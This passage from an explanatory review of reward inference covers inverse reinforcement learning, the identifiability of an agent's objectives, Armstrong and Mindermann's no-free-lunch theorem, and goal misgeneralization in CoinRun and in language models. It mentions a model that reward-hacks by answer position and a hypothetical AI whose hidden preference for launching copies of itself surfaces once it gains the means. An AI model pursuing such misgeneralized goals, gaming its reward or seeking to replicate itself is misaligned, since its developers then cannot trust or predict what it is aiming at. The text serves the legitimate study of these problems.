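| Noisy choices between stretches of behaviour | Only the reward for impossible steps |
| Error-free choices between stretches of behaviour | Impossible steps and scale, and in some environments more |

Noise in an agent's choices can help an observer infer how strongly it prefers one option to another. If the agent always picks the better option, the observer can tell which is better but not by how much. If it sometimes errs, the observer can estimate the size of the difference from how often it does so. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, which is unlikely in real people.

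A kind of data is enough for a given use if all the reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same answer in that use. For example, a perfect agent's policy is enough to find the best policy in the same environment, but may not be enough if the controls change. Some environments also reveal more about the reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grids with the same kinds of square in different layouts. A learner taught in the first grid acquires a reward that works in both, but a learner taught only in the second is left with ambiguity that can cause mistakes in the first, even after unlimited feedback.

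### Recovering the reward from more than one setting

If the observer can design any environment, very few experiments are enough. Amin and Singh's method handles a perfect agent whose reward depends only on the state. The observer first has the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and each round halves the list of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst. The observer then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 100 states and a precision of one per cent, this takes about 20 environments.

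Amin and Singh consider such power over an agent's surroundings unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only put up walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Given the agent's behaviour in a single maze, even the best of the many methods they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. They therefore recommend choosing a series of mazes, each designed to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

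For noisily rational agents, two settings can be enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, first show exactly how much one setting leaves open. In their model the agent also values keeping its choices varied, which is what makes it noisy. Any reward that fits its policy π has the form

R(state, action) = λ log π(action | state) + v(state) − γ × (average v of the next state),

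where λ is the amount of noise, γ is the discount factor and v can be any function of the state. A count of unknowns explains why. The robot has four rewards, one for each action in each room, but its policy supplies only two independent probabilities, so two numbers remain free, one per room.

Suppose that the robot is noisily rational, with λ = 1. Under the original reward, beginning a step in B is worth 1 more than beginning it in A, because the same choice of rooms follows either way. Heading for B is therefore worth 0.9 more than heading for A, and the robot does it with probability e^0.9/(e^0.9 + 1), or 71 per cent. Under the shaped reward with Φ(B) = 5, moving to B pays 4.5 at once but leaves the robot 4 worse off for the next step, and 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 is again 0.9. Changing the discount factor breaks the tie:

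| Setting | Original reward: heads for B | Shaped reward, attached to commands: heads for B |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9 | 71% | 71% |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 62% | 92% |
| Discount factor 0.9, controls swapped | 71% | 0.03% |

An impatient robot gives less weight to the later benefits of being in B, but the same weight to an immediate reward for moving there. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, identifies the reward up to an added constant. This requires that no two value functions other than constants could account for the same reward in both settings. The reward's scale is no longer ambiguous if the observer knows λ.

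In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed how to check this condition by computing the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors. The two-room robot meets the condition if either the discount factor changes or the controls are swapped. Settings that barely differ can also meet it, but they are of little practical use. At a discount factor of 0.89, for example, the two rewards predict 71 and 72 per cent, so the observer would need thousands of observations to tell them apart reliably.

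One setting can suffice if the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition on the transition probabilities, and the robot's setting meets it. If the robot heads for B 71 per cent of the time, B must be worth 1 more than A. However, this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption, which excludes any reward for arriving even before the observer has seen any behaviour.

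More recent theory has not removed the ambiguity that remains when behaviour is observed in only one setting. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result about potential shaping from small tables of states to continuous ones. Other work chooses one reward from those that fit. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) imposes a normalisation, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward has a simple structure, such as being mostly zeros. Choosing a reward this way does not ensure that it is the true one. A preference for zeros would not even single out one reward in the robot's case, because liking B, liking arrivals while hating departures, and disliking breaks in routine all correspond to rewards with exactly two zeros.

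Choosing environments well is more promising. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that picks the environment expected to reveal most about what is still uncertain. With 100 random mazes to choose from, one version did as well after 20 demonstrations as a method that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes in which every goal was out of reach. If an expert wanders at random in such a maze, the reachable squares are all worth the same.

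If part of the reward makes no difference in any of the available environments, the observer can't learn about it from any number of demonstrations, and the inferred reward may fail in a new environment where that part matters. The method's guarantees also assume a known amount of noise and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and the experiments used only small simulated worlds.

### Whether an observer of an AI system could meet the conditions

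Varying the environment is the easiest condition to meet. A tester can put copies of the same system into as many simulated settings as the budget allows, which a psychologist can't do with a mouse. The settings must differ in what the system's actions lead to, not only in appearance, as they did when researchers moved the coin in CoinRun.

The discount factor is much harder to vary, because nobody can directly adjust how patient a finished language model is. Developers could train a second model with a different discount factor, but it might also learn a different objective, and the theorem requires both agents to have the same reward.

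That requirement can also fail when a single system moves between environments, for instance if its aim depends on the wording of the prompt. Cao and colleagues' result offers a partial check, because it allows for the possibility that no reward fits both sets of behaviour. If none does, at least one assumption is false. A good fit is weaker evidence that the assumptions are true, since a wrong model of the agent can also fit.

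Cao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the whole policy, which in practice means watching the system act many times in every state. This is easy with two rooms, but a language model's state includes at least the text so far, and there are far too many possible texts to try, so the observer has to generalise from a sample. Testers know the transition probabilities in a simulation they wrote, but usually not after the system is released. Behaviour may not reveal these probabilities either. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) shows that even knowing the best actions for every possible reward on states and actions would not determine them. The observer also doesn't know what the system itself believes about its surroundings.

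The agent must also be noisily rational in exactly the assumed way. A language model picks each word at random according to probabilities it has computed, and its operator can set how random the choice is, but those probabilities need not reflect the long-term value of each word to the model. A system that chooses badly in some way other than the assumed one will mislead the observer.

Rewards are harder to recover when other agents are involved. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that it can be impossible to recover the exact rewards from one fixed pair of players' policies, and proposes instead finding a reward that produces roughly the same best responses. There are similar compromises for a single agent. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which data from several environments are enough to find the best policy in a new one, even if the reward itself remains uncertain.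 *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that connects this work to economics, likewise reports that sufficiently independent environments can guarantee transfer to a new environment without fully identifying the reward. Such transfer may be enough for a developer to predict a system's behaviour in a known new setting, though it would not reveal the system's objective.

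Observing an agent in more environments does not reveal its preferences about things it cannot influence in any of them. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the world, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent, the reward cannot be identified from any number of experts. The robot will walk to B whether it loves rain or hates it. Similarly, an AI system might care how many copies of itself its developer runs. Its behaviour will not show this preference while it cannot affect the number, but the preference could start to matter as soon as someone gave the system the means to launch copies.

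## Telling what an agent wants from how well it chooses

A student fails an exam that she could have passed. Most people would say she wanted to pass but put off revising for too long. An observer who assumes that people always choose perfectly has to conclude that she wanted something else more. The theorems about rewards that fit the same behaviour cannot be used to choose between these explanations, because they assume that the agent either chooses perfectly or errs in one known way. Without that assumption, the observer has to use a single record of behaviour to infer both what the agent wants and how it turns those wants into actions.

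### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, π, and how its environment works, so watching for longer would add nothing. The observer doesn't know the agent's reward function, R, or its planner, p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, carelessness and bias. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if p(R) = π.

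Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy under some planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function it is given and always returns the policy π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, and it rules out only those planners that could never produce π. This is a *no-free-lunch theorem*, a result showing that no method can succeed without assumptions.

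The two-room robot, which moves from A to B and stays there, has at least these five readings:

| Planner | Reward | What the robot would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the course with the highest return | 1 for each step begun in B | Likes B and gets it |
| Indifferent: always "in A, move; in B, stay" | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing and follows a routine |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving in A or staying in B, otherwise 0 | Wants to do exactly what it does |
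| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for moving in A or staying in B, otherwise 0 | Hates everything it does |
| Anti-rational: picks the course with the lowest return | −1 for each step begun in B | Hates B and always picks the worst course |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy readings degenerate, because anyone can construct them from the policy without learning anything about the agent. The anti-rational reading comes from negating both the planner and the reward. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its opposite: (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so changing both signs does not change the behaviour. A person who wants to be happy, and sometimes fails through bad judgement, can therefore also be read as someone who wants to be miserable and mostly fails.

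Whether the robot needs help depends on which of these readings is correct. The greedy robot is already doing as well as it can, but the anti-greedy one loses 1 on every step, a discounted total of 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, and would be better off if somebody stopped it. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) adds that someone who knows both the planner and the policy can deduce the reward. This only works if the planner responds to rewards. The indifferent planner returns the same policy for every reward, so knowing that an agent has this planner reveals nothing about what it wants.

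New environments, which helped with perfect agents, don't help here. Suppose someone swaps the robot's controls so that "stay" moves it to B. A rational robot that likes B will now choose "stay". An anti-rational robot that hates B will do the same, because going to B is still the worst option by its own objective. The two would also behave the same way in any other environment.

Anyone who acts on the robot's behalf risks a large loss. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, returns lie between −10 and 10, and the worst possible policy falls 20 short of the best. A 2017 theorem by Everitt and others, about agents that see a corrupted version of their reward, implies that for any policy an assistant follows, there is a reward function under which that policy falls at least 10 short of the best. The robot's behaviour rules out no reward functions, so it can't rule out this one.

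### Why preferring the simplest explanation does not help

A robot that hates everything it does sounds contrived, and scientists normally discard contrived theories in favour of simple ones. This preference, known as Occam's razor, is the usual way round a no-free-lunch theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann make it precise with description length, the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. They then argue that it fails in this case:

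1. Any pair that fits the agent also generates its policy. A program that outputs the pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to output the policy. No fitting pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a few lines. The indifferent planner needs "ignore the reward and do this", and the zero reward needs almost nothing. The greedy reading needs "pick the highest reward" and "give 1 if the policy would do this, otherwise 0".
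3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits.

Suppose the shortest pair for a person takes a million bits and each of these conversions adds at most 500. Then describing her as wanting nothing and following a routine takes at most 1,000,500 bits.

The argument needs a condition on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the symbol "0" stands for the reading that people would endorse and every other reading takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language *c-reasonable* if converting any pair into one of the three degenerate pairs, or reversing both its signs, never adds more than c bits. Ordinary programming languages should qualify for a small c, because finding the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison. How small c must be is a matter of judgement, and there is no settled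 definition of a reasonable language.

For any c-reasonable language, they prove that the three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair, and that reversing both signs changes a pair's length by at most c bits. They do not prove that the pair people would endorse is longer than the degenerate ones, though the argument against Occam's razor partly depends on this. A common version of the razor halves a theory's probability for every extra bit, so if the endorsed pair were the shortest, a degenerate pair 500 bits longer would be 2^500 times less probable.

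Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the endorsed reading is much longer. One of their reasons is that it would have to contain so much detail. In an experiment on *anchoring*, the influence of irrelevant numbers on people's judgements, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full description of somebody's planner has to include the size of this effect in every situation and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People can easily say that someone is being irrational, but they could not supply those details.

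People also differ in what they judge to be rational. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Identifying the endorsed reading therefore seems to require information about who is judging, which the agent's policy doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have searched for a very long time without finding a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour.

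These reasons are not conclusive. The shortest program for a person's behaviour is bound to be enormous, so showing that the endorsed reading is long is not enough. If a brain stored its wants in one part and acted on them with another, the shortest program might just describe those two parts, and the endorsed reading would add almost nothing to its length. The variation in people's judgements is harder to answer, since even a complete description of the brain would not show which of its habits are mistakes.

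NIPS published the reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), and one reviewer called the equivalent assumption in an earlier draft strong and unjustified. The reviewer raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation, but still thought that the no-free-lunch theorem added little to the 2017 result and that the argument about simplicity was the main contribution.

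The result about reversed signs does not depend on the conjecture. The two versions differ only slightly in length, and either could be the shorter, since engineers routinely write the same problem as maximising a benefit or minimising a loss. A difference of a few bits in program length is therefore poor evidence of whether someone wants to be happy or miserable.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time as well as length does not penalise the indifferent reading, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward fails because one of the two is trivially short in each degenerate pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complicated would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. In one such mixture, the robot follows a routine in room A and greedily seeks a reward for staying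 put in room B.

### Caring less or choosing carelessly

Most practical methods avoid the no-free-lunch theorem by assuming that the agent is noisily rational. If one of two actions is worth Δ more than the other, such an agent picks it with probability

P = e^(βΔ) / (e^(βΔ) + 1),

where β is the agent's *sensitivity*, which plays the same part as the competence parameter in the mouse example.

Only the product of β and Δ appears in the formula. A value difference of 1 with a sensitivity of 2 gives e²/(e² + 1), so the agent picks the better action 88 per cent of the time. A difference of 2 with a sensitivity of 1 gives the same result. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish an agent that has strong preferences and chooses carelessly from one that has preferences half as strong and chooses twice as carefully. A difference of −1 with a sensitivity of −2 also gives 88 per cent, but describes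 an agent that usually picks the action it values less. Researchers exclude that case by requiring β to be positive, an assumption that no amount of choice data could establish.

For a single agent with a fixed sensitivity, the confusion is harmless. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong value of β only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The confusion matters when comparing agents. Suppose two people are choosing a flat together. In the past, one has picked quiet streets over lively ones 88 per cent of the time, and the other has picked lively streets over quiet ones just as often. A fair compromise depends on which of them cares more, which we cannot tell from their choices.

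The confusion also matters when a single agent's attention varies. A driver who takes the better route on 88 per cent of mornings and 73 per cent of evenings may care half as much about the route in the evening, or she may care just as much but be half as attentive because she is tired.

### Assumptions about how people choose

People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree, even though the no-free-lunch theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. One such assumption might be that someone who touches a hot stove and screams did not want to get burned. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that observation cannot supply them, just as Hume argued that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They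 hope that, given a few such assumptions, data could settle the rest. Where people's assumptions differ, though, somebody has to decide whose to use.

Their analysis of manipulation shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose a woman buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. The advertisement may have made her want the product, or it may have interfered with her planner and left her wants unchanged. If a system that is supposed to satisfy her wants accepts the first explanation, it has a reason to manipulate her into wanting something that is easy to provide. Even a small probability that the new want is genuine can give it this reason, if the want is very easy to satisfy and satisfying it does little damage to her other wants.

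The second explanation removes that reason but creates another danger. A system that believes her choices serve her own wants badly can serve them better by taking the decisions away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model cannot yet represent a person's interest in deciding for herself.

#### Modelling particular biases

A more practical approach is to build known biases into the model of the chooser. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this with methods that infer someone's biases and preferences together. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. They set the burden of the work at 1 and infer how much she values finishing.

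The observer first assumes that Alice is rational apart from random noise. A rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all, so after six days of waiting the observer is nearly certain that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. When she does the work on day nine, the observer can only explain the whole sequence as very noisy choice, so the estimate of how much she values finishing returns to roughly where it started.

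The second model allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give the present far more weight than even the near future. In a simple version, something d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. An effort of 1 counts as 1 today and only ½ tomorrow, so every day it looks better to start tomorrow, until no days are left. With this possibility included, the inferred probability that Alice does not care about the paper never becomes high.

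This works only for biases that somebody has described. Psychologists have documented hundreds, and limits on memory also cause trouble. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it, from which a system might infer that the person wants to reset passwords. It may also be unclear which movements are choices. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, philosophers could disagree about whether this reveals anything about the pilot's values, and a system that sees only the blow can't settle the question.

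#### Learning the planner

Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data. One method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Another learns how people turn rewards into choices from tasks where the researcher knows the reward, then applies the result to tasks where the reward is unknown. Shah and others tested this kind of learning in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, met significant practical difficulties.

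Both methods rely on assumptions. The first assumes that people are close to noisily rational. The other assumes that the researcher knows what people want in the first set of tasks, and that people choose in the same way in the second set. The researcher may be wrong about what people want if, for example, a psychologist pays volunteers for points in a game but some of them would rather finish early and go home.

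### How wrong a model of the chooser may be

Since no model of human choice will be exactly right, it matters how much error an inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate answer this for the three usual models of the chooser. They suppose that the observer has unlimited data but interprets it with the wrong model, and work out when the inferred reward would still give the right answers:

| Assumed chooser | The inferred reward still has the right best policies if | It still ranks all policies correctly if |
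|---|---|---|
| Perfect | The assumption is exactly true | It usually doesn't, even if the assumption is true |
| Noisily rational | The agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only the sensitivity is wrong |
| Rational, but also values varied choices | They found no simple condition | Only the weight on variety is wrong |

The noisily rational model therefore works for almost any pattern of errors if the observer only needs to know what would be best for the agent, as long as no mistake is more common than the right choice. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because she makes the wrong choice on eight days out of nine.

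Skalse and Abate report in their 2023 summary that none of the three models tolerates an error in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions. The later and fuller analysis shows that this holds however small the error is. For example, suppose the two-room robot's true discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. The following rewards then explain its behaviour perfectly: 178 for moving from A to B, −21 for each step it stays in B, −199 for moving back to A, and 0 for staying in A. At 0.89, moving to B and staying there has a return of 8.1, while staying in A has a return of 0. At the true value of 0.9, moving to B and staying there has a return of −11, and the best policy is to keep out of B.

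Few observers would choose rewards of that size to explain a preference for one room over another. Skalse and Abate's proofs cover only the worst case. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Any error about the discount factor, or about what the actions do, allows a difference of at least 0.5, which means the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

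Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed policy, such as those from a limited sample. Under any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, a tiny error can reverse the inferred ranking. Suppose the noisily rational robot has a sensitivity of 1 and gets a reward of only 0.01 for each step in B. It heads for B 50.2 per cent of the time. If the reward is −0.01 instead, it heads for B 49.8 per cent of the time, so a slight error in counting can make a positive reward look negative. The proof relies on agents like this one, which hardly care about anything, and they suggest that it would be natural to exclude such agents.

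Experiments are somewhat more encouraging. A 2021 study by Chan and others, which Skalse and Abate cite, confirmed that a wrong model of the chooser can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but found that improving the model reduced them. So it is worth adding a known bias to the model even if the model still omits others. Skalse and Abate still advise caution about using inverse reinforcement learning to learn what people want, and recommend checking the inferred reward and combining it with other sources of data.

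### Evidence from inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about what can be learned from behaviour, but more may be learned from the process that produces it. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, three kings and two tens. Only four tens would beat her. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can fold, or she can call and compare hands for the money. She may want to win the money, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and in this hand those aims are exact opposites.

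Alice calls, which is equally rational whether she wants the money or wants Bob to win, but she would follow a different procedure in each case. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, having worked out that Bob probably has a weaker hand. If she wants Bob to win, she estimates her chance from his manner and calls if it is below half, having judged that he has the four tens. Someone who could read the procedure in her head would know which she wanted.

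This assumes that the parts of the procedure mean what they appear to mean. A variable named "chance of winning" might track something else, and brains have no labelled variables. Watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret such evidence are already using many normative assumptions.

#### Whether the theorem matters as much for AI systems

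Someone who sees only an AI system's behaviour is in the same position as someone watching a person, but the system's developers can also look inside it. In a conventional chess program, one piece of code scores positions (the reward) and another searches for moves that lead to high scores (the planner), so developers can read both directly. They could still reverse both signs and say that the program's objective is to lose and that it always chooses the worst move for that objective. This makes no difference to an opponent, because the program plays the same moves under either description. The sign matters much more for giving an agent what it wants than for predicting what it will do.

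A trained neural network has no labelled parts. In the grid experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers used probes to recover a map but could not show that the model used it. It is difficult in much the same way to find out whether Alice's variables mean what they seem to.

Records of training are useful evidence of what a network wants, but they are not conclusive. Training adjusts a network according to what it does, so a network that likes B and chooses well scores the same as one that hates B and always picks the worst action by its own preferences. The second seems far less likely to develop, since reversing both the preference and the choice serves no purpose, but this is a judgement about what training tends to produce. It is much less clear whether training would produce a network that seeks B or one that follows a routine that leads to B.

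Developers can also test this by changing how well the system chooses, for example by giving a model more time to reason. Suppose the robot heads for B 71 per cent of the time. If it is noisily rational and extra time triples its sensitivity, it should head for B 94 per cent of the time. If it follows a routine of going to B 71 per cent of the time, extra time should make no difference. The result is informative only if extra time improves the robot's choices rather than changing its routine. The test would also miss a robot that hates B and uses the extra time to get better at picking the worst course.

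The difference between these readings matters in practice when developers build a more capable version. A model that seldom does harm because it plans badly may do more harm once it plans well, while one whose reward penalises harm should not. To tell which they have, developers need to separate the planner from the reward, which may be impossible if the network has no such parts. If a network had learned only a set of habits, its behaviour would still fit infinitely many pairs of planner and reward, none of which would describe how it works.

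## Unknown beliefs and behaviour in new situations

Even if developers separated a system's planner from its reward, and found that it chooses well and has exactly the objective they hoped for, they might still be unable to predict what it will do in new situations, because behaviour depends on beliefs as well as objectives. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. If the bear does believe this, we would expect it to stay awake through an unusually warm winter. But cold weather and short days have always come together, so the bear may be responding to the short days instead, and then it will hibernate even in a warm winter. Its objective is the same in both cases, and its behaviour in past winters is consistent with either belief.

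### A known objective with an unknown model of the world

Bellot and colleagues work out how far behaviour in one setting determines behaviour in another. They make the observer's task easier by assuming that the agent always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and that the observer can see how much utility each decision brings. The agent predicts consequences with an internal *causal model*, which has a rule for how each variable depends on the others and on unobserved background factors. The model also predicts the effects of *interventions*, in which someone sets a variable directly instead of leaving it to its usual causes. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for what follows each decision in the observed setting. This is reasonable for a system that has been trained there for a long time.

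Different causal models can give the same probabilities, so an observer cannot tell from grounding which model the agent has. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it would be a mistake under every internal model that fits the data. The agent is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

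#### The medical example

An AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to maximise the number of patients who recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1 in this example. Patients come in five equally common kinds, but nobody can see which kind a patient is.

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fails | Works |
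| 2 | 0 | Fails | Works |
| 3 | 0 | Works | Fails |
| 4 | 1 | Works | Works |
| 5 | 0 | Fails | Fails |

Treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so the system prefers treatment 1. A hospital now wants to use the system for people who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1. Kinds 1 and 4 had that blood pressure already, so nothing changes for them. Nobody has ever seen the other three kinds with a blood pressure of 1, and the system could believe anything about how they would respond. Here are two internal models that both agree with the whole of the table above:

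| With blood pressure fixed at 1 | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for |
|---|---|---|
| First internal model | Kind 4 (20%) | Kinds 1, 3, 4 and 5 (80%) |
| Second internal model | Kinds 2, 3, 4 and 5 (80%) | Kinds 1 and 4 (40%) |

A system with the first model will prescribe treatment 1 and a system with the second will prescribe treatment 0. Their records up to that day would look the same, and a longer record from ordinary patients would not help tell the two systems apart.

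#### What the observer can still rule out

The main theorem shows that an observer can rule out a decision after someone fixes a variable if and only if some alternative is better even in the least favourable case. In that case, everything the observer has not seen turns out badly for the alternative and well for the decision.

In the example, 40 per cent of patients had a blood pressure of 1 and would recover on treatment 1. How the other 60 per cent would respond to it is unknown, so with the second drug, treatment 1 could work for anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of patients. The range for treatment 0 is 20 to 80 per cent. Because the ranges overlap, the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The data still exclude some beliefs, because treatment 0 can be better by at most 40 percentage points (80 against 40) and treatment 1 by at most 80 (100 against 20). Without any data, either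 could be better by as much as 100 percentage points.

The system's behaviour is easier to predict if the new situation was already common in training. Suppose 90 per cent of patients had a blood pressure of 1, and that among them treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time, as before. Under the second drug, treatment 1 would work for at least 90 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for at most 55 per cent, so the observer could be sure that the system would not prescribe treatment 0. By the same arithmetic, the observer could be sure of this whenever more than two thirds of patients had that blood pressure.

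Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions one at a time, which mostly widens the range of possible beliefs:

| What the observer knows | Treatment 0 better by at most | Treatment 1 better by at most |
|---|---|---|
| The system is grounded and the drug fixes blood pressure at 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The same, but the system's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| The new patients are older and 90% have a blood pressure of 1, for unknown reasons | 0.55 | 1 |
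| The system pursues its own measure of health, which is positive for at least 90% of patients who recover | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | 1 | 1 |

In the fourth row, the observer no longer knows the objective. The observer can still make some predictions if the system's own measure of health is closely tied to recovery, but if the observer knows nothing about that connection, both figures go to 1. All these bounds allow for every causal model that fits, however odd, so a real system may be more predictable than they suggest. Watching a grounded system in several settings narrows the range, much as watching an agent in several environments helps an observer recover its reward.

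#### Beliefs about fairness and harm

An observer can learn even less from behaviour about whether a system regards its own decisions as fair. By one common definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have turned out equally well had that person belonged to another group. Suppose a treatment works for 70 per cent of women. To judge whether this is fair, the system needs a belief about how many of those women would have recovered had they been men. Bellot and colleagues prove that, whatever the system has done, it could believe that anywhere from none to all of them would have recovered. An observer can therefore never show from behaviour alone that a system means to be unfair or believes it is even close to fair.

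Success rates do limit what the system can believe about harm. Under the definition they use, a decision harms a patient if the patient would have been better off under some default decision. If treatment 1 is the default for the ordinary patients above, it works for 60 per cent of them and treatment 0 for only 40 per cent, so a grounded system that prescribes treatment 0 must believe that it is harming at least 20 per cent of patients. Among patients with a blood pressure of 1, treatment 1 works for everyone and treatment 0 for half, so at least 20 per cent of all patients would recover whichever treatment they got. The system therefore cannot believe that it is harming more than 40 per cent.

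### Goals that agree in training and part later

Two goals can match each other in the same way as the two medical models. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same best policies in every situation that training includes. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. It may learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. These reports differ only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer had made mistakes with a learnable pattern during training, the system could have got full marks only by predicting what the engineer would say.

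Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not favour any of the systems that perform perfectly in an ambiguous environment over the others, it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. The proof does not establish how often this happens. Real training methods probably do favour some systems, because some goals are easier to learn than others, so experiments are needed to determine the likely outcome.

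#### What the CoinRun agent was after

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the best-known experiment of this kind, in which an agent ignored a coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with a reward of 10 for getting the coin and no other reward. The enemies and obstacles varied a great deal between levels, which made the agent good at getting through them, but the coin was always at the end. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, new agents were much better at going for it.

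The original agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall. To find out which, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right. But the part of its network that estimated future reward gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, and these were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from those estimates would have expected it to stop there.

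Similar agents in other games were just as hard to predict from their training. One learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, so its training didn't show whether it was looking for the colour or the shape. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Another agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it earned its reward by opening chests with the keys. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

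#### The same problem in language models

Recent work has found the same ambiguity in the type of network behind language models. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 79 small models that learned to turn English statements into questions. "The dog can swim" becomes "Can the dog swim?" whether the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb. All 79 models got perfect scores on sentences of this kind. On sentences such as "The dog that can swim will bark", where the two rules give different questions, some models followed one rule and some the other. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a cruder case, in which the right answer in training was always A and the model learned to choose answers by their position.

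These are rules for answering rather than goals. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, came closer to testing values. They first trained two copies of a model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, in different ways. One copy's documents explained them by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies to express those cheese preferences. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. An observer who saw only the cheese training could not have known which preferences to expect from either copy.

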